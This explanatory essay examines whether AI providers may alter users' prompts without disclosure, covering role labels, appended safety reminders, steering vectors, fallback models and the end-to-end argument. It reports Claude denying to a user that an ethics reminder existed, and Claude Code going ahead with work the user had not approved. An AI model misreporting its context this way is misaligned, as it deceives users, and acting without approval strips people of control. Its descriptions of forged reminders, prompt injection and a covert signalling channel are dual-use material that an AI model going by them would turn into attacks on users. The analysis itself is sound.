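# Should AI Providers Be Permitted to Alter User Inputs Without Disclosure?

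## How a prompt reaches a model and where it can be changed

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude let people send messages to a model and read its replies. Before a message reaches the model, the company that runs the service combines it with instructions, background facts and the conversation so far. The model bases each reply on this whole text, which is called the context.

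When a company assembles the context a model reads, it can change what the user wrote. It can add a sentence, replace some of the wording or remove a passage, and the user may never learn of it. Input alteration means any such change the company makes before the model reads the text, whether to the content of the user's message or to who appears to have written it. Companies have reasons for altering inputs, including safety. The dispute over whether they must tell users resembles an older one about internet providers that slowed or changed their customers' traffic. Much of the argument on either side depends on how the context is assembled.

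### The parties and what they can see

The provider is the company that runs the model and receives the requests, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer is a business or person who builds a product on the provider's model, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. Developers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Journalists often call AI companies "developers", but the word has a narrower meaning here. The user is whoever wrote the input, usually a person in a chat application. A developer who sends their own text through the API is also a user.

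The provider can inspect the entire context because its own computers hold it when the model runs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, acknowledges that everyone else sees less. Developers receive the model's output but may not know that OpenAI has inserted instructions, or what those instructions contain. People using a finished product typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the traffic between the model and other programs, but they may not know about instructions from either the developer or OpenAI.

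### From the message box to the model

When someone sends a message in a chat application, the application places other material around it. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions, goes at the front. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviour. An earlier version of that page, *System Prompts*, reproduces the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt, which opens with facts about the model and Anthropic's products "in case the person asks".

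Anthropic publishes only some of these prompts. For its current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for other chats. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who follows the company's prompts closely, noted in September that it publishes none for two of its other products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

The application also sends the earlier messages with each new prompt, because a model retains nothing of a conversation between replies. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI cuts it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Removing text is therefore an ordinary part of running these systems, even when safety is not the reason.

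The model's input may also include stored memories and retrieved documents. Stored memories are notes that the service has kept from past conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe memory as on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans, with a settings page where users can edit or delete each item. Retrieved documents are web pages, files or search results that a program has fetched because they seem relevant to the question. Both can substantially affect a reply, even if the user typed none of the text.

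Next the software marks each part with a role label that shows its source. OpenAI uses five labels: "system" for messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the user's input, "assistant" for the model's own replies and "tool" for the output of other programs, such as a search engine. Finally the software joins everything into one sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. The sequence includes the labels in the form of special tokens, which mark where each message begins and identify its author.

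A software package from OpenAI shows this last step in a few lines of code. The programmer supplies three messages: a default system message, a developer's instruction to talk like a pirate, and a user's greeting. The package turns them into a single list of tokens. The model then continues that list one token at a time to produce its reply, which the application displays.

An API request contains less added text than a chat in an app. Anthropic's *Token counting* gives an example with a model's name, the system text "You are a scientist" and the user message "Hello, Claude", and the text comes to 14 tokens. A second example, with a one-line question about the weather and a description of one tool for looking it up, comes to 403 tokens. In both cases the developer chooses the system text and which earlier messages to include. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its own apps do not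 apply to the API.

Developers know exactly what they sent, unlike most people using a chat application, but they do not know exactly what the model received, because the provider may add to it. Anthropic warns that its token counts are estimates and may include tokens that it adds automatically for "system optimizations", for which it does not charge. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages into a developer's request to steer the model.

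### An invented example

Suppose a parent is using a chat application while cleaning a bathroom. The parent has asked about mould, the model has suggested a bleach spray, and the application has fetched the label of one such product. The parent now writes, "What should I never mix with this spray, and how much would be dangerous?" The provider's software flags the question as slightly risky and adds a sentence to the end of it. The table lists the context in the order the model reads it and shows where a provider could change it.

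| Role label | Text | Who wrote it | What a provider could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | "You are a friendly household assistant. Keep replies short." | Provider | Add, reword or drop instructions |
| System | "Memory: the user has a two-year-old and prefers metric units." | Provider's memory feature | Add, reword or leave out a memory |
| User and assistant | The earlier question about mould and the model's suggestion of a bleach spray | User and model | Shorten, summarise or cut the history |
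| Tool | "Contains sodium hypochlorite. Use in a ventilated room." | Manufacturer of the spray | Choose another document, or remove passages from this one |
| User | "What should I never mix with this spray, and how much would be dangerous?" | User | Replace the wording, or mask part of it |
| User (same message) | "Please keep the answer general and leave out any amounts." | Provider | This is the addition |

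The last row is an appended instruction, which is text that the provider adds to the user's message. Both sentences sit in one message under one label, and nothing in the context shows that they have different authors, so the model may take the instruction for the user's own words. On screen, the parent sees the question as they typed it, followed by a reply that names acids and ammonia but gives no amounts. They may conclude that the model does not know the answer, or that nobody does.

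### Why the label and the position matter

An instruction that works in one part of the context might have no effect in another, because providers train their models to weight instructions by role label. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and run, ranks the roles from most authority to least as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to ignore instructions in tool output unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority.

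Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions in tool output with suspicion too. Its guide for developers, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, advises them to put their own instructions under the user label, after the tool output, because Claude may ignore instructions inside the tool output or flag them as an attack. If the provider in the example had inserted its sentence below the text from the spray bottle, the model might well have ignored it.

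Order also matters. When two messages with the same level of authority conflict, OpenAI wants the model to follow the later one. This rule covers separate messages, but the last sentence of a single message probably has a similar advantage, since people tend to put their final qualifications at the end.

A provider could also have put the restriction in the system prompt, which outranks the user. The system and user labels would then show that the restriction and the request for amounts came from different parties, and the model could openly decline part of the request. If the restriction is inside the user's message instead, the user seems to have asked for amounts and then changed their mind. The model has no disagreement to explain, so it will probably leave the amounts out without comment. An appended instruction has less formal authority than a system prompt but may hide the provider's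 role more thoroughly.

A label is a few tokens among what may be thousands, and a model responds to it only because its training contained many examples in that format. The format also affects test results. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) attributes part of the gap between gpt-oss-20b's published scores and the scores others could reproduce to the model's training on a message format very different from OpenAI's standard one.

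A label also does not prove who wrote the text. The application sets the label, and OpenAI allows developers to submit "assistant" messages that its model never produced. OpenAI also describes the user role as, in part, "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so text under that label may not come from a user even in routine operation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. A model may therefore confuse a provider's additions with the user's words even when the provider labels them correctly.

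### Other places where a provider can intervene

Changing the text is one of several ways to influence a reply. Many of the others begin with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. Anthropic suggests that developers use a small model as a classifier to screen users' input before it reaches the main model. The classifier only labels the text, and the provider or developer decides how to act on the label.

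One option is fallback, in which the provider sends a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Claude apps automatically send a flagged Fable 5 request to the most recent Claude Opus model and notify the user which model handled it. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn fallback on.

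Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and act on the model or its reply. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, which adjusts the numerical settings that determine how it turns input into output. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of these settings, so a provider can keep a modified variant beside the original with little extra storage. An output filter checks the finished reply and blocks or edits it before the user sees it.

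Unless the provider gives notice, users may find it hard to tell these methods apart, or to tell them from a model that simply answered badly. A provider can also combine them. On June 10, Willison (2026) quoted the safeguards that Anthropic first announced for Fable 5, which included three methods that users would not see: prompt modification, steering vectors and light fine-tuning. The company switched to visible fallback within days.

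OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. In the Model Spec, OpenAI also promises to be transparent when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour in those products. The second promise might be broad enough to cover an appended instruction, but OpenAI's examples are system messages and local laws.

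Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should take guarantees about what happens while a model is running as seriously as their published accounts of how it should behave. For user inputs, the narrow question is whether a provider should be permitted to change a prompt, without telling the user, before it reaches the model.

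## What counts as altering a user's input

A workable definition is that a provider alters a user's input if, before the model reads it, the provider changes its content or who appears to have written it. Most of what providers do to a message before it reaches the model, such as splitting the text into tokens, changes neither.

Applying the definition means comparing the text the user sent with the text shown as theirs in the context. In the invented example, the parent cleaning the bathroom sent one question, but the context showed both that question and a request to leave out amounts as the parent's, so the provider had altered the input.

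### The parts of the definition

The definition covers only the provider because the provider can act on every request without anyone else seeing it do so. A shop that rewrites its customers' questions before passing them to a model raises a similar problem, but the customers' complaint is then with the shop. A phone's keyboard also changes people's words, but it does this on the screen, before they press send. Software that the provider writes for the user's computer does count. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on the user's machine, but Anthropic decides what it adds to a request.

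A user's input includes everything they send, even text someone else wrote. People paste in emails and attach contracts because they want the model to read those documents as they are. If a provider removed a clause from an attached contract, the user would get advice that ignored that clause. The earlier conversation messages in a developer's request are also part of the input, including those a model wrote.

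Content means the words, numbers and images in an input, and the order they appear in. Splitting text into tokens does not change the content, because anyone with the same software can turn the tokens back into the original text. Rejecting a message does not change its content either, since the model never receives a different version.

The definition mentions apparent authorship because a provider can mislead a model about the user without changing the wording of their message. It could insert a separate message under the user label, or falsely state in the system prompt that the user has asked for short answers. It could also move the user's words under the tool label, where the model would give them much less weight.

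A change counts as altering the input only if it happens before the model reads the text. An output filter that deletes a paragraph from a reply may do as much harm, but it alters the answer, and the model has still answered the question the user asked.

The definition deliberately leaves out secrecy, bad motives and harm. If it required secrecy, a provider could make the same change to the same sentence before and after publishing a notice, and only the first would count as an alteration. The definition should leave open whether concealing an alteration is deceptive.

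### Five questions that separate the cases

Many alterations are harmless, and some are useful. Five questions help to tell which ones deserve concern:

1. Did the provider add, rewrite or remove something?
2. In whose voice does the change appear to the model?
3. Can the user find out?
4. Does the change serve the user, third parties or the provider?
5. Can the user decline it?

When a provider adds text to a user's input, the user's own words are still in the context, and the model may notice that an added last sentence fits badly with the rest. Rewriting discards the original wording, as when image generators expand a short prompt into a longer one. Removing text may leave no trace. In a small example that affects developers, Claude models can return "thinking blocks", which hold the model's reasoning, and developers send these back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved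 thinking*, blocks from several recent models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and in any other account the API "drops them, with no error".

The voice of a change depends on its role label, any other marks around it and its tone, and providers have some choice over these. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a feature that lets developers add an instruction partway through a conversation under the system label. If the system prompt at the start of the context is edited instead, the provider's computers must redo their stored work on everything that follows. Avoiding that extra work is an innocent reason to put a late instruction inside the user's message. The reason is weaker now that the API accepts system messages at the same point, although some models still do not support them.

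Whether a user can detect a change depends largely on where it happens. Claude Code's users can send its traffic through a logging proxy, a program that records each request as it leaves their computer. yalindogusahin, a GitHub user, did this with version 2.1.158 and found that the tool was using system messages in the middle of conversations. Nobody outside the company can record text that a provider adds on its own servers, so users depend on the provider to disclose it. The provider can make a general disclosure, which is a published statement that it may intervene in some kinds of request, or a per-event disclosure, which is a notice each time it does. For example, developers who turn on a test feature get per-event disclosure of dropped thinking blocks, which Anthropic lists in a field of the API's response.

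A change can serve several parties at once, and its stated purpose may not show whom it serves. It helps to ask who would lose something without it. In June 2026, R2Copilot (2026) published an analysis of code in Claude Code that ran when a user had redirected the tool's requests to an address other than Anthropic's. The code checked whether the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones, and whether the address matched a list of domains or contained the name of an AI laboratory. It recorded the result of the address check by swapping an apostrophe for a nearly identical character. Penligent, which sells security software, described this as a "covert environment-classification channel" inside text sent to the model. The person typing would have lost nothing without it. The swap did not alter the user's input because the apostrophe was in Anthropic's own text, but the same swap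 in the user's message would have done so.

Users can decline a change if they can turn it off in a setting, or if the provider rejects the message and lets them reword it. With the test feature for thinking blocks, for example, the developer can have the API reject a request instead of dropping a block when the history behind that block has changed. Users have to know about a change to decline it, but many know about changes they have no way to refuse.

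### The reminders in Claude's apps

Anthropic has described one practice that meets the definition. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model that the company may send it reminders or warnings when a classifier flags something or another condition is met. It lists six: an image reminder, a cyber warning, a system warning, an ethics reminder, an "ip" reminder (presumably about intellectual property), and a long-conversation reminder. The same six appear in the Opus 4.7 prompt from April 2026 and in one from November.

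Anthropic also says the long-conversation reminder is "appended to the person's message by Anthropic". It is meant to help Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, and Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The prompts do not include the locations of the other five reminders or the wording of any of the six.

In the same passage, Anthropic warns that users can add text to the end of their own messages inside tags (short labels that mark where the text begins and ends) and present it as coming from Anthropic. Claude should therefore be cautious with tagged text in the user's turn, especially if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values. Anthropic adds that its own reminders will never reduce Claude's restrictions.

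This warning is needed because the provider and the user write in the same part of the context, and either can type the same tags. The model therefore has to judge a reminder by the instruction it contains. That should stop most forged permissions. A forged restriction would be harder to catch, because it resembles the reminders Anthropic says it sends. If a user pasted in a web page that ended with a fake reminder to avoid some subject, Claude might well obey it.

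Everything else about the reminders comes from users. *Injection Attempts*, a web page that collects such texts and describes them as based on leaked prompts, gives what it presents as the wording of five of the six reminders. In its version, the cyber warning tells Claude to refuse "even if the user insists". The ethics reminder says that a classifier has flagged the message but that the message may be harmless. It then tells Claude to "avoid mentioning or responding to this reminder directly", because only Claude will see the reminder by default.

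Anthropic has not published that instruction, and a model could have invented it. The same doubt applies to the long-conversation text. One of its lines, about not encouraging self-destructive behaviour, closely matches a sentence in the published system prompt. This fits Anthropic's account, since a reminder of Claude's instructions would naturally repeat some of them. But the line would also match if a user had asked for the hidden text and Claude had pieced together an answer from its system prompt.

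*Does Opus 4.7 generate deceptive denials about its own* describes one user's attempt to detect a reminder. The user, who works on AI gateways, the software that passes requests between applications and models, sent Claude "How are you?" with its letters reversed. Claude's displayed reasoning included "the ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically", but when the user asked about this, Claude replied that there was no such reminder. When shown a screenshot, Claude conceded, but then suggested that it had imagined the reminder. In another session, the user asked for the text word for word, and Claude's reasoning mentioned that users should not be made aware of the reminder. The user pointed this out and the chat ended. After that, when the user ran similar tests, the model switched from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 4, an older model.

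The author calls the results inconclusive but was struck that Claude mentioned the ethics reminder before anyone had asked about it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a reminder was attached. Anthropic names the ethics reminder in the published Opus 4.7 prompt, so Claude probably had the phrase in its context and could have guessed that odd-looking text would trigger one. Users had also complained publicly about the reminders since at least September 2025, and Opus 4.7's knowledge runs to the end of January 2026, so it may have learned the supposed wording in training. As a control, the author planned to ask about a "reversed text reminder" that almost certainly does not exist, but the switch to Sonnet 4 prevented this. Whether or not an ethics reminder was attached to that message, Claude was wrong to tell the user that no such thing existed, because Anthropic's own prompt lists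 one.

Some testimony is weaker still. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* is credited to a woman and a persona she runs on Claude, and the persona narrates much of it. It describes the reminder as "structurally indistinguishable from a request the human typed", and recounts, as a first-hand memory, refusing a different injected instruction in October 2025. A model has no memory of an earlier conversation beyond the text someone supplies, so this cannot be a first-hand memory. The claim about structure is partly right, because the reminder does sit in the user's message. But if the reconstructed texts are accurate, the reminder is enclosed in tags and refers to the user as "the person", which gives a model good clues that someone else is speaking.

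People also noticed effects on their conversations. A user quoted in UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* complained that every sufficiently long chat turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were, and the magazine reports that the instructions appeared in Claude's displayed reasoning. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post on how companies handle users in distress, criticises the insertions for damaging trust and proposes that Anthropic simply end any chat it finds suspicious enough, which would at least be visible to the user.

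### Hard cases

The table applies the definition and the five questions to seven hard cases and to the long-conversation reminder. The answers for invented cases assume that the provider gives no special notice.

| Case | Input alteration? | What changed | Voice | Can the user find out? | Whom it serves | Can the user decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | No | Nothing the user sent | Provider | Only if someone publishes or captures it | Depends on the instruction | Rarely |
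| Safety sentence in the user's turn | Yes | Addition | User | No | Third parties, sometimes the user | No |
| Claude's long-conversation reminder | Yes | Addition | Anthropic, inside the user's message | In general, but not each time | User and provider | Only by starting a new chat |
| Corrected typing error | Yes | Rewriting | User | No, if the screen still shows the original | User | No |
| Shortened conversation | Yes | Removal, or rewriting as a summary | User, or provider for a summary | Often in general, rarely in detail | User and provider | By starting a new chat |
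| Masked card number | Yes | Removal | User, with a gap or a visible mask | If the mask appears on screen | User and provider | Only if there is a setting |
| Fallback to another model | No | The model | User, unchanged | Yes, in Claude's apps | Mainly third parties | In the API, not in the apps |
| Steering vector | No | The model's internal activity | Nobody | No | Same as the safety sentence | No |

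A hidden system prompt can change a reply more than most alterations to a user's input do. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco blames one for Claude Code's habit of going ahead with work he had not approved. When he asked the model why, it produced a passage stating that the user "is not watching in real time" and cannot answer questions. If that passage is genuine, it misinformed the model about him. It still did not alter his input, because it attributed no request to him and appeared under the provider's label. Faults in such prompts can also go unnoticed. Anthropic reverted a change to Claude Code's system prompt on April 20, 2026, after finding that, combined with other changes, it had made the tool worse at programming. Users' reports of this and other faults had at first been hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

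If adding a system prompt counted as altering a user's input, nearly every AI product would be doing it. There are still good reasons to worry about system prompts that are kept secret.

The safety sentence is the clearest alteration of the seven, even though it leaves every word the user typed unchanged. A person who signs a letter has not agreed to a line that someone later adds above the signature. If the provider puts the sentence in tags that name the provider as its author, the model is less likely to attribute it to the user, but the input is still altered because the message differs from the one the user sent.

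It is safer to count even the correction of a typing error as an alteration, and then to permit it readily, since it serves the user and rarely matters. A threshold that excluded trivial changes would require the provider to know which changes are trivial. A programmer who asks why the command "pritn" does not work has typed the error on purpose, and correcting it would make the question meaningless. The apostrophe in Claude Code also shows that a change of one character can carry information.

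Shortening a conversation is sometimes unavoidable. *Context Compaction*, an unofficial analysis of Claude Code, estimates that a busy two-hour programming session uses more than 400,000 tokens, twice the model's limit. This is a reason to permit removing the user's earlier messages, but the model still doesn't read them, and they may be the ones that matter most. *Context Compaction* explains that a program that simply cuts the oldest messages loses the user's original aim and begins to contradict earlier decisions.

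Providers also remove some of the model's own reasoning from earlier in a conversation. *Edward James Young's Shortform* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that reasoning tokens are discarded between steps, and Anthropic's, which describes a similar removal for some older and smaller models. This counts as input alteration when a developer sends thinking blocks back and the API drops them, but not when a person uses a chat app, because that person never sent the reasoning.

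Masking a card number mostly protects the person who typed it, and few would object, but it can still keep that person from getting the help they asked for. They may be asking why a payment form rejects the number, or the digits may not be a card number. The last digit of a card number is a check on the others, and about one in ten random numbers of the same length passes that check, so a filter that relied on length and the check digit would also mask some serial numbers. If the app masks the digits on screen before the user presses send, the user has sent the masked version, so the provider has not altered the input.

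With fallback, the user's message is unchanged but goes to a different model, which users may care about a great deal. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports strong objections when OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic notifies users of the switch and has prepared the replacement model to discuss it. In the Opus 5 prompt of October 30, 2026, Anthropic tells the model that the user may have chosen Fable and "may be confused about this situation". The prompt also includes a statement that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users report no such disclosure for the ethics reminder.

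### Whether a rule about text would be easy to avoid

A provider can use a steering vector instead of an added sentence. One common way to make one is to run a model on many prompts, with and without an instruction such as "Keep the answer general", and record the numbers that represent its internal activity at a chosen point. The vector, *v*, is the average difference between the two sets of numbers. When a new request arrives, the provider replaces the activity at that point, *h*, with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the steering. In the bathroom example, the parent might get the same vague answer as before, even though the context contained only the parent's own question.

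A sentence and a vector would seldom have identical effects. A sentence can give a precise instruction, such as to name the chemicals but leave out the amounts, whereas a single vector is better suited to broad tendencies like caution or brevity. For many safety purposes, a broad tendency would be enough. The definition nevertheless excludes the vector, because the model receives the same text the user sent.

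A rule that covered only text would therefore be easy to avoid, at least for a provider that controls the model. For example, a ban on only undisclosed prompt modification would not have covered the steering vectors and light fine-tuning that Anthropic first announced for Fable 5.

It makes more sense to keep the definition narrow and apply a duty of disclosure more broadly, to anything a provider does because of what a particular request contains. That duty would cover the safety sentence, the steering vector and the fallback, all of which begin when a classifier flags a message, but not a system prompt that is the same for everyone. Widening the definition to include anything that affects a reply would not help much, because it would cover system prompts, ordinary training and every update to the model, and users would learn very little from a notice that applied to every reply.

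There would still be a reason to treat text separately. An appended sentence makes the parent appear to have asked for a guarded answer, while a steering vector makes the model more guarded without that effect. If the sentence stays in the conversation's history, the model may keep treating it as the parent's preference when they ask about something else.

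## The end-to-end argument and the provider's place in the channel

Network engineers have argued since the 1980s about how much a network should do to the messages it carries. In an influential 1984 paper, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that only the programs at the two ends of a communication can perform some functions completely and correctly, because the network between them does not know enough about what the communication is for. Applied to AI, this end-to-end argument is a reason to leave prompts alone, or at least to tell users about changes. How far it applies depends mostly on whether a provider is more like the network that carries a message or the person who receives it.

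### Careful file transfer

The paper's main example is a program that has to move a file from computer A to computer B without damage. The transfer has five steps:

1. On computer A, the transfer program asks the file system to read the file from the disk.
2. The program hands the data to A's communication software, which splits it into packets, the small units that networks carry.
3. The network moves the packets from A to B.
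4. Communication software on B takes the data out of the packets and passes it to the part of the transfer program that runs there.
5. That part of the program asks B's file system to write the data to the disk.

Damage can happen at any step. A's disk may return the wrong data, software on either computer may copy data incorrectly, and a processor or its memory may have a momentary fault. The network may lose, change or duplicate a packet. Either computer may crash partway through.

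A network designer could add enough checks to make sure that packets arrive intact, but the transfer program would still have to guard against faults outside the network. Saltzer and colleagues therefore put the check at the ends. They store the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost always changes if they do. After B writes the file, it reads the copy back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer has succeeded. If they differ, the program can start again, whatever the cause of the error.

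"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes what happened at M.I.T. when programmers relied on the network instead. The system checked packets as they travelled between gateways, the computers that join one network to another, but did not protect the data while a gateway was storing it. Programmers knew about the checks and assumed that the whole journey was reliable. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. Many of an operating system's source files passed through that gateway repeatedly. The fault corrupted some of them, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

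Saltzer and colleagues accepted that even an incomplete repair inside the network can save a great deal of time. Suppose a network loses one message in every hundred, and the losses are independent. The chance that a file of *n* messages arrives whole is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 messages and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 messages. A program that could only resend the whole file would almost never finish sending a long one. Repair inside the network can also be wasteful, because programs that do not need it still incur its overhead, and the network may do the job worse because it has less information.

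What counts as correct delivery can depend on the use, so a network that treated all speech alike would serve some uses badly. In a live phone call, a delay does more harm than a damaged packet, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. In a recorded message, a short delay hardly matters, but accuracy does because the listener can't ask anyone to repeat what was lost.

### Endpoints that do not trust each other

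By the end of the 1990s, the people and computers at the ends often no longer cooperated. Clark and Blumenthal (2000), in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, pointed to spam, attacks and the growing number of third parties, including governments and employers, who wanted a place in other people's communications. They thought the end-to-end argument offered no obvious way to reason about a third party that inserts itself without the ends' agreement. People's reactions depend on who is involved. Most people who grew up with free speech will side with dissidents against a repressive government that wants to listen in, but fewer are sure whose side to take when the dissidents are called terrorists.

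In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal later proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", meaning that a function belongs wherever its users can trust something to perform it properly. That place may be a server in the middle, such as a mail company's spam filter, as long as the user chose it. They object to services that users did not choose. For example, some hotel networks intercept a guest's outgoing email and send it through the hotel's own mail server. The hotel means to help, because the guest's usual server may refuse connections from far away, but it has overridden the guest's choice. Clark and Blumenthal add that trust applies to a particular role. Someone may trust a router to forward their data without trusting it to keep that data private.

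Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002), in *Tussle in Cyberspace*, use "tussle" for the ongoing contest between users, internet providers, governments and others whose interests conflict. They advise engineers to design systems in which the parties can choose, rather than trying to settle these contests themselves. They add that it matters whether others can see the consequences of a choice, since people sometimes choose differently in public. They ask, for example, whether users should be able to download and read the rules an administrator has set for blocking traffic at a firewall, and they suggest requiring devices to reveal any limits they impose. But they call such disclosure "a courtesy, not a real requirement", because they see no obvious way to enforce it.

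The closest precedent for altered prompts is a proposal for services inside the network that would change content on its way to the reader, such as by translating web pages. Floyd and Daigle (2002), in *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services*, assessed this proposal for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. They recommended that either the reader or the publisher explicitly authorise any such service. They also wanted publishers to be able to find out what a service had done to their content at a reader's request.

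Their main example was a virus scanner that rejects a researcher's paper about viruses because it mistakes the paper for a virus. The reader has little way to discover the mistake, and the researcher, who has the strongest reason to correct it, may never hear of it. A classifier that screens prompts for dangerous subjects can make the same error.

### The argument applied to prompts

Adapted to AI, the argument has four steps:

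1. Only the user knows the purpose of a message.
2. A layer of the system that does not know the purpose cannot correct the message reliably.
3. Changes made in that layer will therefore sometimes break what the user was doing.
4. The provider should therefore leave such changes to the user, or at least make them visible.

The provider can know part of the user's purpose, because the message usually reveals some of it and a provider that has handled millions of similar questions may recognise a confusion the user has not noticed. But users nearly always know something relevant that they have not written down. A parent, a novelist or a poisoner could ask what not to mix with a bleach spray in exactly the same words. The argument requires only that the provider usually knows less about the purpose than the user does, which is hard to deny.

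The claim about reliable correction is less convincing for AI than it was for networks. A network in 1984 moved packets without interpreting them, but a provider can use one language model to rewrite prompts for another, and the first may interpret a request as well as the second. Still, faults that a system introduces differ from faults that may be the user's own. Saltzer and colleagues note that a network can remove duplicate packets it created. If a program sends the same request twice, however, the network cannot tell whether the second is a mistake.

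Rewriting also cannot add information about the user's purpose if the software learns about that purpose only from the original message. This is the data-processing inequality, I(*P*; *M′*) ≤ I(*P*; *M*), where *P* is the user's purpose, *M* is the original message, *M′* is the rewritten one, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the original. Real models are not ideal readers, so clearer wording may help them, and stored memories may give the provider information about the user that the message lacks. Appending an instruction leaves all the original information in place but adds false evidence about what the user wants.

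Some changes will break something. The faulty gateway at M.I.T. made only one error per million bytes and still ruined files. But models also misread prompts that nobody has altered. A critic who argues that a provider should stop making a change would have to show that the change breaks more than it fixes, and the end-to-end argument provides no way to measure this.

The conclusion gives providers two options: make changes visible or leave everything to the user. The end-to-end argument supports the first much better than the second. Most people do not want to shorten their own chat histories, and someone planning a poisoning will not censor their own question. Saltzer and colleagues accepted partial help from lower layers. They also cite, with approval, the computer scientist Butler Lampson's view that a lower layer may provide a function if applications can replace it with their own. For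 prompts, the equivalent would be a setting that turns the change off.

The case for visibility is closer to the original reasoning. The file transfer can survive many kinds of fault because computer A gets a checksum back and compares it with its own. A user gets back only a reply, which may be poor for many reasons and doesn't show what text the model read. A notice would do part of the checksum's job, but it would still depend on the provider's honesty. Clark and Blumenthal explain why in their later paper: a computer that deliberately corrupts a file can return the checksum of the correct version.

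### The provider as the recipient

Suppose a postal worker opens a letter and adds "Please keep your answer short" above the signature. Almost everyone would think this wrong, even if the writer tends to get long, tedious replies. The worker's job is to carry the letter, and neither the writer nor the addressee asked for help.

A provider can object that it is more like the recipient of a letter than the postal worker who carries it. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is writing only to OpenAI's service. The recipient of a letter may skim it, hand it to an assistant with a note attached or throw it away, and the writer cannot complain that anyone interfered with the post. On this view, altering a prompt is part of how the provider reads a message addressed to it.

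The strongest objection to using the end-to-end argument here is that the provider is the recipient of the user's message, not its carrier. The objection is partly right, because a provider that alters a prompt is not tampering with a message on its way to somebody else. The limits of encryption also support it. Clark and colleagues call encryption the ultimate defence against a carrier that reads or changes messages, but a user cannot hide a prompt from the company whose computers must process it. Users therefore have to rely on the provider's word more than they would on a carrier's.

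The word "recipient" is ambiguous, though. In their later paper, Clark and Blumenthal distinguish the computer where data ends up from the person who wanted the exchange. They imagine someone in St. Louis who directs a computer in San Francisco to send a file to another in Boston. The two computers are the ends of the transfer, but they act for the person in St. Louis, who is an end in a more important sense. As Clark and Blumenthal observe, sometimes "one actor's end is another actor's middle". For the provider, a prompt has arrived when it reaches the provider's servers, but the user wants an answer from the model, so for them it has not arrived until the model reads it.

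A consulting firm is a better comparison than the post office. Suppose a client sends a firm a brief asking which of two factories to close. The firm is plainly the recipient. Before passing the brief to a consultant, a manager decides that the report should not cover the cost of redundancies, perhaps for a good reason, such as the firm's lack of expertise in employment law. If the manager puts this in a separate memo, the consultant knows where the restriction came from and can mention it in the report. If the manager types it into the client's brief, the consultant will assume the client wanted it and see no reason to mention it. The client then receives what looks like a full answer and may close the wrong factory.

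The firm was free to limit the work or turn it down. Its mistake was to attribute the limit to the client and then present the report as an answer to the client's own question. Someone who replies to a letter gives the writer reason to think the reply is to the letter they sent. The same is true of an AI provider that returns a response to a user, whether or not it also matters that the model was misled. How misleading the response is depends on what the client expects. If the firm had told its clients that it sometimes adds restrictions to their briefs, the manager's note would be less misleading, although the client still wouldn't know whether this report was affected.

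### A design principle creates no right

Even if the end-to-end argument applied perfectly to prompts, it would not show that users have a right to unaltered ones. Saltzer and colleagues were writing about where to put functions so that systems work properly and efficiently. They compared their argument to Occam's razor and called it a guideline, so an engineer who ignores it may build a worse system without wronging anybody.

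The same issue came up in the debate about internet providers. *Designed for Change* (2009), a report from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, disputes the belief that the end-to-end principle forbids network operators from actively managing traffic, even to improve the service. Where network neutrality rules do restrict operators, they are binding because they are law.

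The objection works against anyone who treats the 1984 paper as a source of rights, but the paper's engineering claims can still support a moral argument. If hidden changes sometimes break users' work and users cannot detect them, the provider is exposing users to a risk they cannot manage. Whatever one thinks about network design, the provider needs to justify imposing that risk.

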